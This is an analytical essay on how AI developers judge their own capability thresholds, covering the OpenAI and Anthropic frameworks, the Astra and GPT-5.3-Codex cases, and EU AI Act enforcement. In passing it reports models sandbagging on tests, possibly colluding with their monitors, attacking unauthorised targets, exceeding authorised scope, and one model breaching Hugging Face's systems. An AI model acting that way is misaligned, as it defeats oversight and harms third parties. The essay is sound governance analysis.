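Most capability thresholds are written in words that somebody has to interpret. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it lets the novice do more than they could have done without the model.

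In a hypothetical trial, 10% of novices produce a workable plan without the model and 20% do so with it. The model doubles their success rate but makes no difference to nine novices out of ten. Because the framework gives no number for judging the size of the effect, an employee who wants to release the model can honestly call it small while a worried colleague honestly calls it large.

It does prevent one convenient answer. Staff must compare the model with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots existed. The company therefore cannot find that its model gives no meaningful help merely because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help. (Whether a company may relax its safeguards because of what rivals do is a separate matter.)

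Numerical thresholds also require judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The framework's example is the step from o1 to o3, two OpenAI models, in four weeks. Staff can measure the time, but they have to judge whether a new model improves on the last as much as o3 did on o1.

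A threshold that requires a sustained effect also triggers late. Anthropic has a comparable threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of its research, which the company has found it has not met. Suppose that research at some company suddenly goes twice as fast, and the staff want to see six months of this before they call it sustained. By then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in a year, all under its old safeguards. OpenAI partly avoids this problem with an alternative test, under which a "superhuman research-scientist agent" is enough by itself, but that phrase leaves even more to judgement.

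At the end of November 2026, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as one basis for thresholds shared across the industry, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A perplexity threshold would leave less room for argument than one based on "meaningful assistance". But like training compute, perplexity does not measure danger directly. Two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in what they can do with a web browser and a week to work.

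### Looking for the ability

Because developers cannot let people try to make weapons with a model's help, they test the model with proxies, such as exam questions about laboratory work or simulated computer networks to attack. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule out the dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI's staff then weigh expert opinion, attempts to provoke the model and the quality of the tests, and reach what the company calls a "holistic judgment".

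A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it includes giving the model better tools, clearer instructions and more attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer system each time it tries, and each attempt is independent. A tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, but with 50 attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A developer's report based on one attempt can therefore understate what a criminal could do with the model by trying 50 times.

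METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the features that developers' frameworks share. OpenAI accordingly treats the result of a single round as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better methods. This is sensible, but it does not establish how much higher the true level might be or when testers may stop.

The model may also hide its ability in tests, which the *Preparedness Framework* calls sandbagging. Under the framework, staff should find a way round this or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. Staff must again use their own judgement to make that estimate.

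When tests become too easy, developers turn to other evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model scored near the top of most of the company's automated tests of research ability, so the tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it.

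These employees used the model every day and knew the work better than any outsider. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and there were only sixteen of them. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, about one in six employees could still have held the opposite view, given the result.

Developers also use their own models to gather evidence. OpenAI runs automated attackers against its safeguards, and uses other models to read a model's reasoning and report suspicious behaviour, since there is too much material for people to read. However, models trained by the same company in similar ways may share weaknesses, so an automated attacker may miss the same gap that the safeguard leaves open. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mentions that a model could collude with the models overseeing it.

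### "We cannot rule it out"

Since the tests leave so much doubt, the result often depends on what a company does when it is unsure. It can add safeguards only once the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold, or it can add them unless the evidence shows that the model has not. The second approach moves the burden of proof from those who think the model is dangerous to those who think it is safe.

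A simple calculation shows why the second is usually better. Let p be the chance that the model has reached the threshold, H the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile on average if:

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If the harm from an unprotected dangerous model is a hundred times the cost of safeguards, a company should add them whenever the chance that the model meets the threshold exceeds 1%. A company that waited until the model was more likely than not to meet the threshold would leave many dangerous models unprotected. The precautionary approach produces more false positives but fewer false negatives, and a false positive here means only that a harmless model has stronger safeguards than it needs.

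Anthropic's policy ranks safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). A model needs the third level, ASL-3, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In an early example of a developer judging its own threshold, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

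In one of Anthropic's trials, people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Nobody knew how much of this advantage would carry over to laboratory work. Anthropic responded with software that screens conversations for help with such weapons, and with tighter security around the model's parameters, including limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and kept its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the older ASL-2 safeguards.

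Anthropic applied the precautionary rule even though doing so was inconvenient, but it also controlled what the rule required. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It may have had good reasons, since such theft is very hard to prevent. Still, a company that expects to reach a threshold can loosen the resulting requirements before it announces that it has reached the threshold.

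Google DeepMind builds some caution into its tests by setting an "alert threshold" below the level it considers critical. In 2025 its model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. An alert threshold gives the staff time to prepare, but they still have to judge how far below the critical level to set it.

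OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that, as a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. This statement describes past practice and does not commit the company to continuing it. The document also refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving a figure. A company that follows this rule must still decide when it has ruled something out, and nothing stops it from accepting weak evidence.

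### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of a model it named Astra shows the whole sequence. A model reaches the company's Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a user gives it only a general goal. (Software makers have had no time to fix an unknown flaw, so security engineers call it a zero-day.)

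OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay to Astra's release.

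OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that require a model to write attacks for known flaws. But its training data might have included discussions of those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two zero-days while doing so. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

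On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but the announcement describes complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued from this that the threshold was not yet met. Instead, it interpreted "many" loosely, against its commercial interest, which is the best evidence in the case that the company was trying to judge honestly.

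In the same announcement, OpenAI also concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

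OpenAI had evidence that it had improved the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, although separate software could have caught some of those. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks alongside tempting targets that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

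The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. The company can answer that it had not yet determined that the threshold was met, and that it was writing the missing standard as it went. The first answer is hard to reconcile with its practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. The second is more persuasive, but the August announcements listed security measures without presenting them as a Critical standard. On 1 September, OpenAI set out what Critical safeguards had to achieve and, in the same announcement, said it had found Astra's safeguards sufficient.

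So the company could end its duty to halt by writing a standard, and its duty not to release by deciding that it had met that standard, without anyone else's agreement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, warned about this when that version came out. It objected that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

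### Findings that a threshold was not met

A company that finds a threshold met usually announces new safeguards, which outsiders can examine. If it finds that the threshold was not met, nothing changes, so outsiders have less to examine. Self-interest is also more likely to distort this second kind of finding.

Anthropic decided that neither Claude Mythos 5 nor Claude Opus 5.5, two powerful models from 2026, had reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This threshold is harder to test than the one behind the ASL-3 decision. For a known weapon, testers can compare a model's advice with a recipe that works. No such recipe exists for a weapon that nobody has made, and making the weapon to check the advice would be a crime. The testers have to rely on related tasks, such as designing harmless molecules, and on experts' opinions about whether the model's ideas are both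 new and workable. If an expert finds no workable idea, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have asked it the right question.

The clearest known mistake of this kind happened at OpenAI and concerned monitoring rather than release. In the summer of 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

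Before the breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly its largest training runs and the use of its models inside the company. That was a reasonable use of limited resources, but it depended on OpenAI judging correctly which work was risky. After the breach, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. On 7 August it added every other use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computation the monitored work needs. This gives a company a steady incentive to conclude that a model does not need monitoring, even if nobody involved is dishonest.

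### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI has also had to defend how it interpreted its own rules. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. This was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that the *Preparedness Framework* requires at that level. The accusation mattered legally because SB 53, a Californian law, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

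The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so this protection guards against the model itself rather than criminals who use it. The risks column beside it describes two dangers, that criminals will carry out more cyberattacks and that a model will get round OpenAI's own controls. The sentence on the second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

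The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally. GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, and the column requires protection against misalignment for such models and lists no exception.

OpenAI read the two columns together. It argued that the protection against misalignment addresses only the risk that a model will evade the company's controls, and that this risk arises only if the model also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, so it saw no need for the extra protection. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify what it meant.

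The watchdog has the better reading of the text. The condition appears in a description of a risk, not in the list of duties, and a company that wanted to limit the duty could have repeated the condition's four or five words there. OpenAI's reading does fit the table's purpose, because a model that cannot act for long without direction is less able to escape control, however good it is at hacking. But the framework's entry on long-range autonomy does not clearly help OpenAI. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories", and cybersecurity is one of those categories. OpenAI could reply that the entry lists only a "potential response" and concerns only models that have long-range autonomy.

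Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, its conclusion depended on a second determination, that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The framework gives no tested threshold for long-range autonomy. The first version tracked "model autonomy" as a main category. In April 2025 OpenAI split that category and moved long-range autonomy to a list of abilities to study further, partly because some of them could not yet be measured rigorously. Ten months later, OpenAI relied on the absence of this ability to avoid a safeguard. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, and applying the same caution to autonomy would have been more consistent.

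A court would normally interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, if nothing else settled the meaning. The framework has no such rule, so the interpretation of the company that wrote it prevails unless a regulator or judge intervenes. The company also interpreted the text when it was about to release a model. It could have removed the ambiguity earlier, before it knew which reading would suit it.

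### Decisions against the company's own release

Developers have also made decisions that hurt their own commercial interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. That same month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and it later acknowledged that this had hurt its competitive position.

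OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of good faith than its finding that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, because shelving the model meant giving up a product. The Critical finding delayed OpenAI by weeks, and it could then present GPT-6 Astra as the most powerful and most carefully protected model it had made. Likewise, Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 finding cost money but did not keep Opus 4 off the market, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 on the day it released the model.

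But OpenAI was under pressure to be cautious. Its models had broken into another company's systems a few months earlier, and another incident would have lost it customers and led to lawsuits and new regulation. Self-interest can therefore be a reason for caution when the public is watching and the harm would be traced to the company. It is a much weaker reason when a danger is uncertain, would appear years later or would be hard to connect with one developer's model. OpenAI also gave up only one product and went on releasing other models, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

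When a company cancels a promised release, it has to explain why, so outsiders can count the cancellations. They can't count the models that passed when they should have failed, because the company chose the tests and publishes the evidence. A few honest decisions against its own interest show that a developer can rule against itself, but outsiders would need access to its test results, including the unpublished ones, to find out how often it should have done so.

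## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that finds its own model dangerous must normally add the safeguards its framework requires. But OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic promises to delay its most powerful models mainly when it is well ahead of its rivals. Each company decides for itself whether these conditions are met, although it knows far less about its rivals' models than about its own and faces fewer constraints if it finds its rivals careless or close behind.

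### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025, with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
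3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This is a permissive trigger, so a company that wants to release a model sooner will tend to err towards declaring it met. The first condition counteracts this, because OpenAI's safeguards stay in place while there is doubt about whether that condition is met.

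The third condition does not stop risk from building up across developers. If a rival's unprotected model already helps criminals, OpenAI can argue that a second poorly protected model adds little. A third developer can then make the same argument about its own model. If each new model adds a tenth of the original risk, ten more companies can double the risk, even though each adds little. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the framework came out.

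The clause is probably still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but version 2 still seems to apply. OpenAI justified its release of GPT-6 Astra by the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on the clause.

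### Anthropic's lead condition

PC Gamer quotes a passage from Anthropic's original policy that required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise was never absolute, since the 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further and made the duty to delay depend on competitors from the start.

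Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) describes two situations in which the company must delay development and deployment if its safety measures fall short. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk. Neither duty applies if even one competitor is about to have such a model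 and cannot make a strong safety argument.

Anthropic must confirm a fact about a rival before it is required to wait, so uncertainty makes delay less likely. OpenAI, by contrast, must confirm such a fact before it may relax. The duty that comes with a lead is also easier to end than to start, because it takes clear evidence to start but only a change of belief to end. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

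American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and its estimates of its lead have a standard deviation of four months. If "clear evidence" means being 95% sure of having any lead, Anthropic would need an estimate of at least 6.6 months (1.645 × 4). It would get one only 19% of the time. These figures are invented, but a duty that depends on clear evidence of a small lead will seldom apply.

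Anthropic could also dispute that its model is highly capable. In July 2026 it specified that the test of doubled progress requires the overall pace to speed up. If AI tools make progress much faster but other factors slow it by as much, the model does not meet this test. In November the research organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. If METR was comparing this with progress without AI help, its finding does not by itself establish that the test was met.

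Some of the policy does not depend on rivals. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, and says it may pause even when the policy does not require it. If it defends a decision mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. These procedures are better than those in OpenAI's clause, though the trustees would probably depend on Anthropic's staff for information about rivals.

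The company gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if the careful ones stop, the least careful set the pace. The second is that the old policy discouraged honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that reaching a higher threshold could have forced a costly pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

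The second reason is a good one, because staff can make a finding more honestly when less depends on it. But such a finding also protects the public less. Anthropic could instead have kept the duty to pause and let somebody else decide when it applied. The company itself writes that third parties would probably be the best judges of developers' safety arguments.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists objections by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One is that version 3 abandons the commitment to slow down or stop alone when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. This is fair, since the company now writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

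Other developers have used similar conditions. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month included a test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A model is less likely to meet that test if another company already sells one with the same ability.

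### Compared with countermeasures

A state that takes countermeasures also departs from a duty because of what somebody else has done. Most of the conditions the law places on it have only a weak counterpart in these policies, or none:

| Condition on a countermeasure | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's lead condition |
|---|---|---|
| The other side has committed a wrong | Not required; the rival may have broken no rule | Not required; a rival only has to be close behind |
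| The injured side first asks it to comply | Not required | Not required |
| Notice | A public acknowledgement, with no waiting period | A risk report every three to six months, with no advance notice |
| Proportionality | Safeguards stay above the rival's, and overall risk does not meaningfully rise | No limit based on what the rival did |
| Duty to resume | Not among the four conditions | The duty to delay returns if there is clear evidence of a lead again |

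The purpose is also different. If France turns away American planes, it puts pressure on the United States to keep its promises. A developer that lowers its safeguards puts no pressure on a careless rival, and may encourage it by making it look less bad in comparison. The harm falls mainly on the public, who did nothing wrong. Neither policy has an own-risk rule that would hold the developer responsible for a sincere mistake about its rival.

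### Two sincere findings

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have safeguards worth 10 points on an agreed scale. Each can see only 60% of the other's safeguards, such as how often its models refuse dangerous requests. Neither can see the rest, such as the other's internal monitoring and protection against theft. Both follow a rule like OpenAI's that lets a company lower its safeguards if its rival's seem weaker, but requires it to stay one point above what it believes the rival has.

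Alder sees 6 points of safeguards at Birch and lowers its own to 7, believing it is still the more careful company, but it has fallen below Birch. Birch then sees 60% of Alder's 7 points, or 4.2, and lowers its safeguards to 5.2. Alder sees 3.1 and goes down to 4.1. Neither company lies, and each believes at every step that it is the more careful one.

If x is the level at which both stop, s the share each can see and m the required margin, then:

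x = s × x + m, so x = m ÷ (1 − s)

With s at 0.6 and m at 1, both companies' safeguards fall from 10 points to 2.5. If each company could see 90% of the other's safeguards, the formula would give 10, meaning neither would lower its safeguards.

Alder's first finding was false. Birch's reply was partly right, because Alder had lowered its safeguards, though by less than Birch thought. A false positive can therefore cause the change that justifies the next finding, and an outsider who arrived late would think each company had correctly found the other less careful than before.

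If Alder knew that 40% of Birch's safeguards were hidden, it would allow for them, estimate Birch's total correctly and stay at 10. But it does not know the share, and a rival with good secret safeguards looks much like one with none. OpenAI's promise to confirm the change "rigorously" should stop Alder at the first step, provided Alder treats missing information as a reason to wait. A company under pressure to release may instead treat it as evidence that its rival is careless.

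### Does restraint help careless rivals?

The defence of these clauses is that a careful developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a worse one. This can be true. Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends on which of two companies first builds a very powerful system. It is 5% if the careful company does so and 20% if the careless one does, and each has an even chance. The average risk is 12.5%. Now the careful company takes a long pause, which cuts its own risk to 2% but also cuts its chance of being first to 20%:

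0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%

The pause makes the world more dangerous in this case. But if the rival's risk is only 6%, the same pause lowers the average risk from 5.5% to 5.2%. Even against the careless rival, a short pause that leaves the careful company a 45% chance of being first lowers the average risk from 12.5% to 11.9%. So the defence holds only if the rival is much riskier and the pause gives up much of the lead. The company has to judge both, and its staff can easily believe that their competitors are much riskier.

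The record so far gives the defence limited support. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Yet that September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) said Anthropic was winning the race. The fact that a company kept its position after one delay does not show that a longer delay would be safe. But Anthropic's July policy concedes that the situation it fears, in which it stops while less careful developers go ahead, "has not yet arisen".

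Anthropic has since delayed another model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) described voluntary steps that included moving the start of the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to Reuters, he said no incident had prompted the delay. Freedom Bunker noted that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic evidently thought a six-week delay was worthwhile even though its rivals were still moving ahead.

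Amodei also weakens the argument that safety work requires being in front. He writes that a company that isn't the leader still influences others by its good example, though less strongly, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A careful company that races to keep its lead therefore helps create the fast pace it uses to justify racing.

### What coordinated pacing would need

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they held back together. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) used the term in reporting on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included OpenAI researchers. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the expected surge in AI abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive,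 Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. It said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show compliance, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September, Amodei (2026) turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier.

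Evaluators inside both Alder and Birch could see the safeguards that each company hides from the other. But under Amodei's plan their main task is to check whether a company does what it claims to do. Alder needs to know whether Birch's safeguards are comparable to its own, and two companies can each keep very different promises. A shared finding would also require:

- a list of the developers whose conduct counts,
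- a common scale for comparing safeguards,
- somebody with access to all of them who may tell each company the result without passing on trade secrets,
- a rule on what the others may do if one company falls short, and when they must return to the agreed level.

Limited access is already a problem for evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

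Under competition law, an agreement among competitors to slow their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing and exchanges of safety information. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies could verify it. A proposal in Lawfare would have American antitrust authorities issue guidance that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating cooperation as automatically illegal.

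A law that bound every developer equally would make most of these findings unnecessary, because no company's duty would depend on its rivals' behaviour. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, a period the responsible agency could extend. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls hopelessly inadequate. Comparing 14 days with 60 gives a rough idea of how much restraint a company thinks it can exercise when its competitors don't do the same.

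An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. American companies would still have to judge how close those developers were, without evaluators inside the Chinese laboratories.

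## Regulators, auditors and outside evaluators of AI thresholds

The European Union's AI Act binds every developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, so a company cannot escape its duties because a rival is careless. The Act also takes part of the determination away from developers by having the European Commission, the EU's executive, decide which models fall under the strictest rules. The Commission's AI Office enforces those rules. Several American states have also passed laws on frontier AI, but these mostly hold developers to thresholds that the developers write themselves.

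### How a model comes under the strictest European rules

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers must test these models for dangers, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

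Suppose a Californian company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and sell it in Europe. Training will take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model will cross the line. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text in force since July 2026, sets out what happens next:

1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers allocate computing power in advance, so the company should know the total before training ends.
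2. With its notice, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission rejects the argument if the company has not backed it up sufficiently. The model then counts as one with systemic risk.
4. If the company keeps quiet, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out about it.

A model below 10^25 FLOP enters the class only if the European Commission designates it. The Commission's criteria include the model's tested capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. The company can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

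The company therefore has to show that a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold does not belong in the class, while the Commission has to show that a model below it does. If the evidence about two similar models is equally thin, the one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will stay in the class and the one trained with 0.9 × 10^25 will stay out.

The Commission can also act on an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. *Article 90*, as published on the website RGPD, allows the panel to send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the class. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (Springlex, 2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes, to send one. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter but does not have to. The panel cannot declare a threshold met, though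 it can put the Commission in an awkward position by sending a well-argued alert.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Article 52 settles only whether a model belongs to the class, not whether the model can help somebody make a biological weapon or whether its safeguards are good enough. For those questions, most developers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

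Under that chapter, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its model and decides whether to go ahead. It sends the AI Office its framework and a report on the model but does not need the office's approval before release. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search.

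The Code therefore delegates the most important determination to the developer, much as the companies' own safety frameworks do, but under the Code the Commission can overrule the developer afterwards. If the company's information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. If the tests raise serious concern, the Commission can demand stronger safeguards or the model's withdrawal from the market, and it can fine a company that refuses. The fine for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

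Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### The first months of enforcement

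The Commission's powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

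The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, probably on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives that date. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

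In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks their models had carried out during tests. The Office did so after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relied on a Euronews report. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions.

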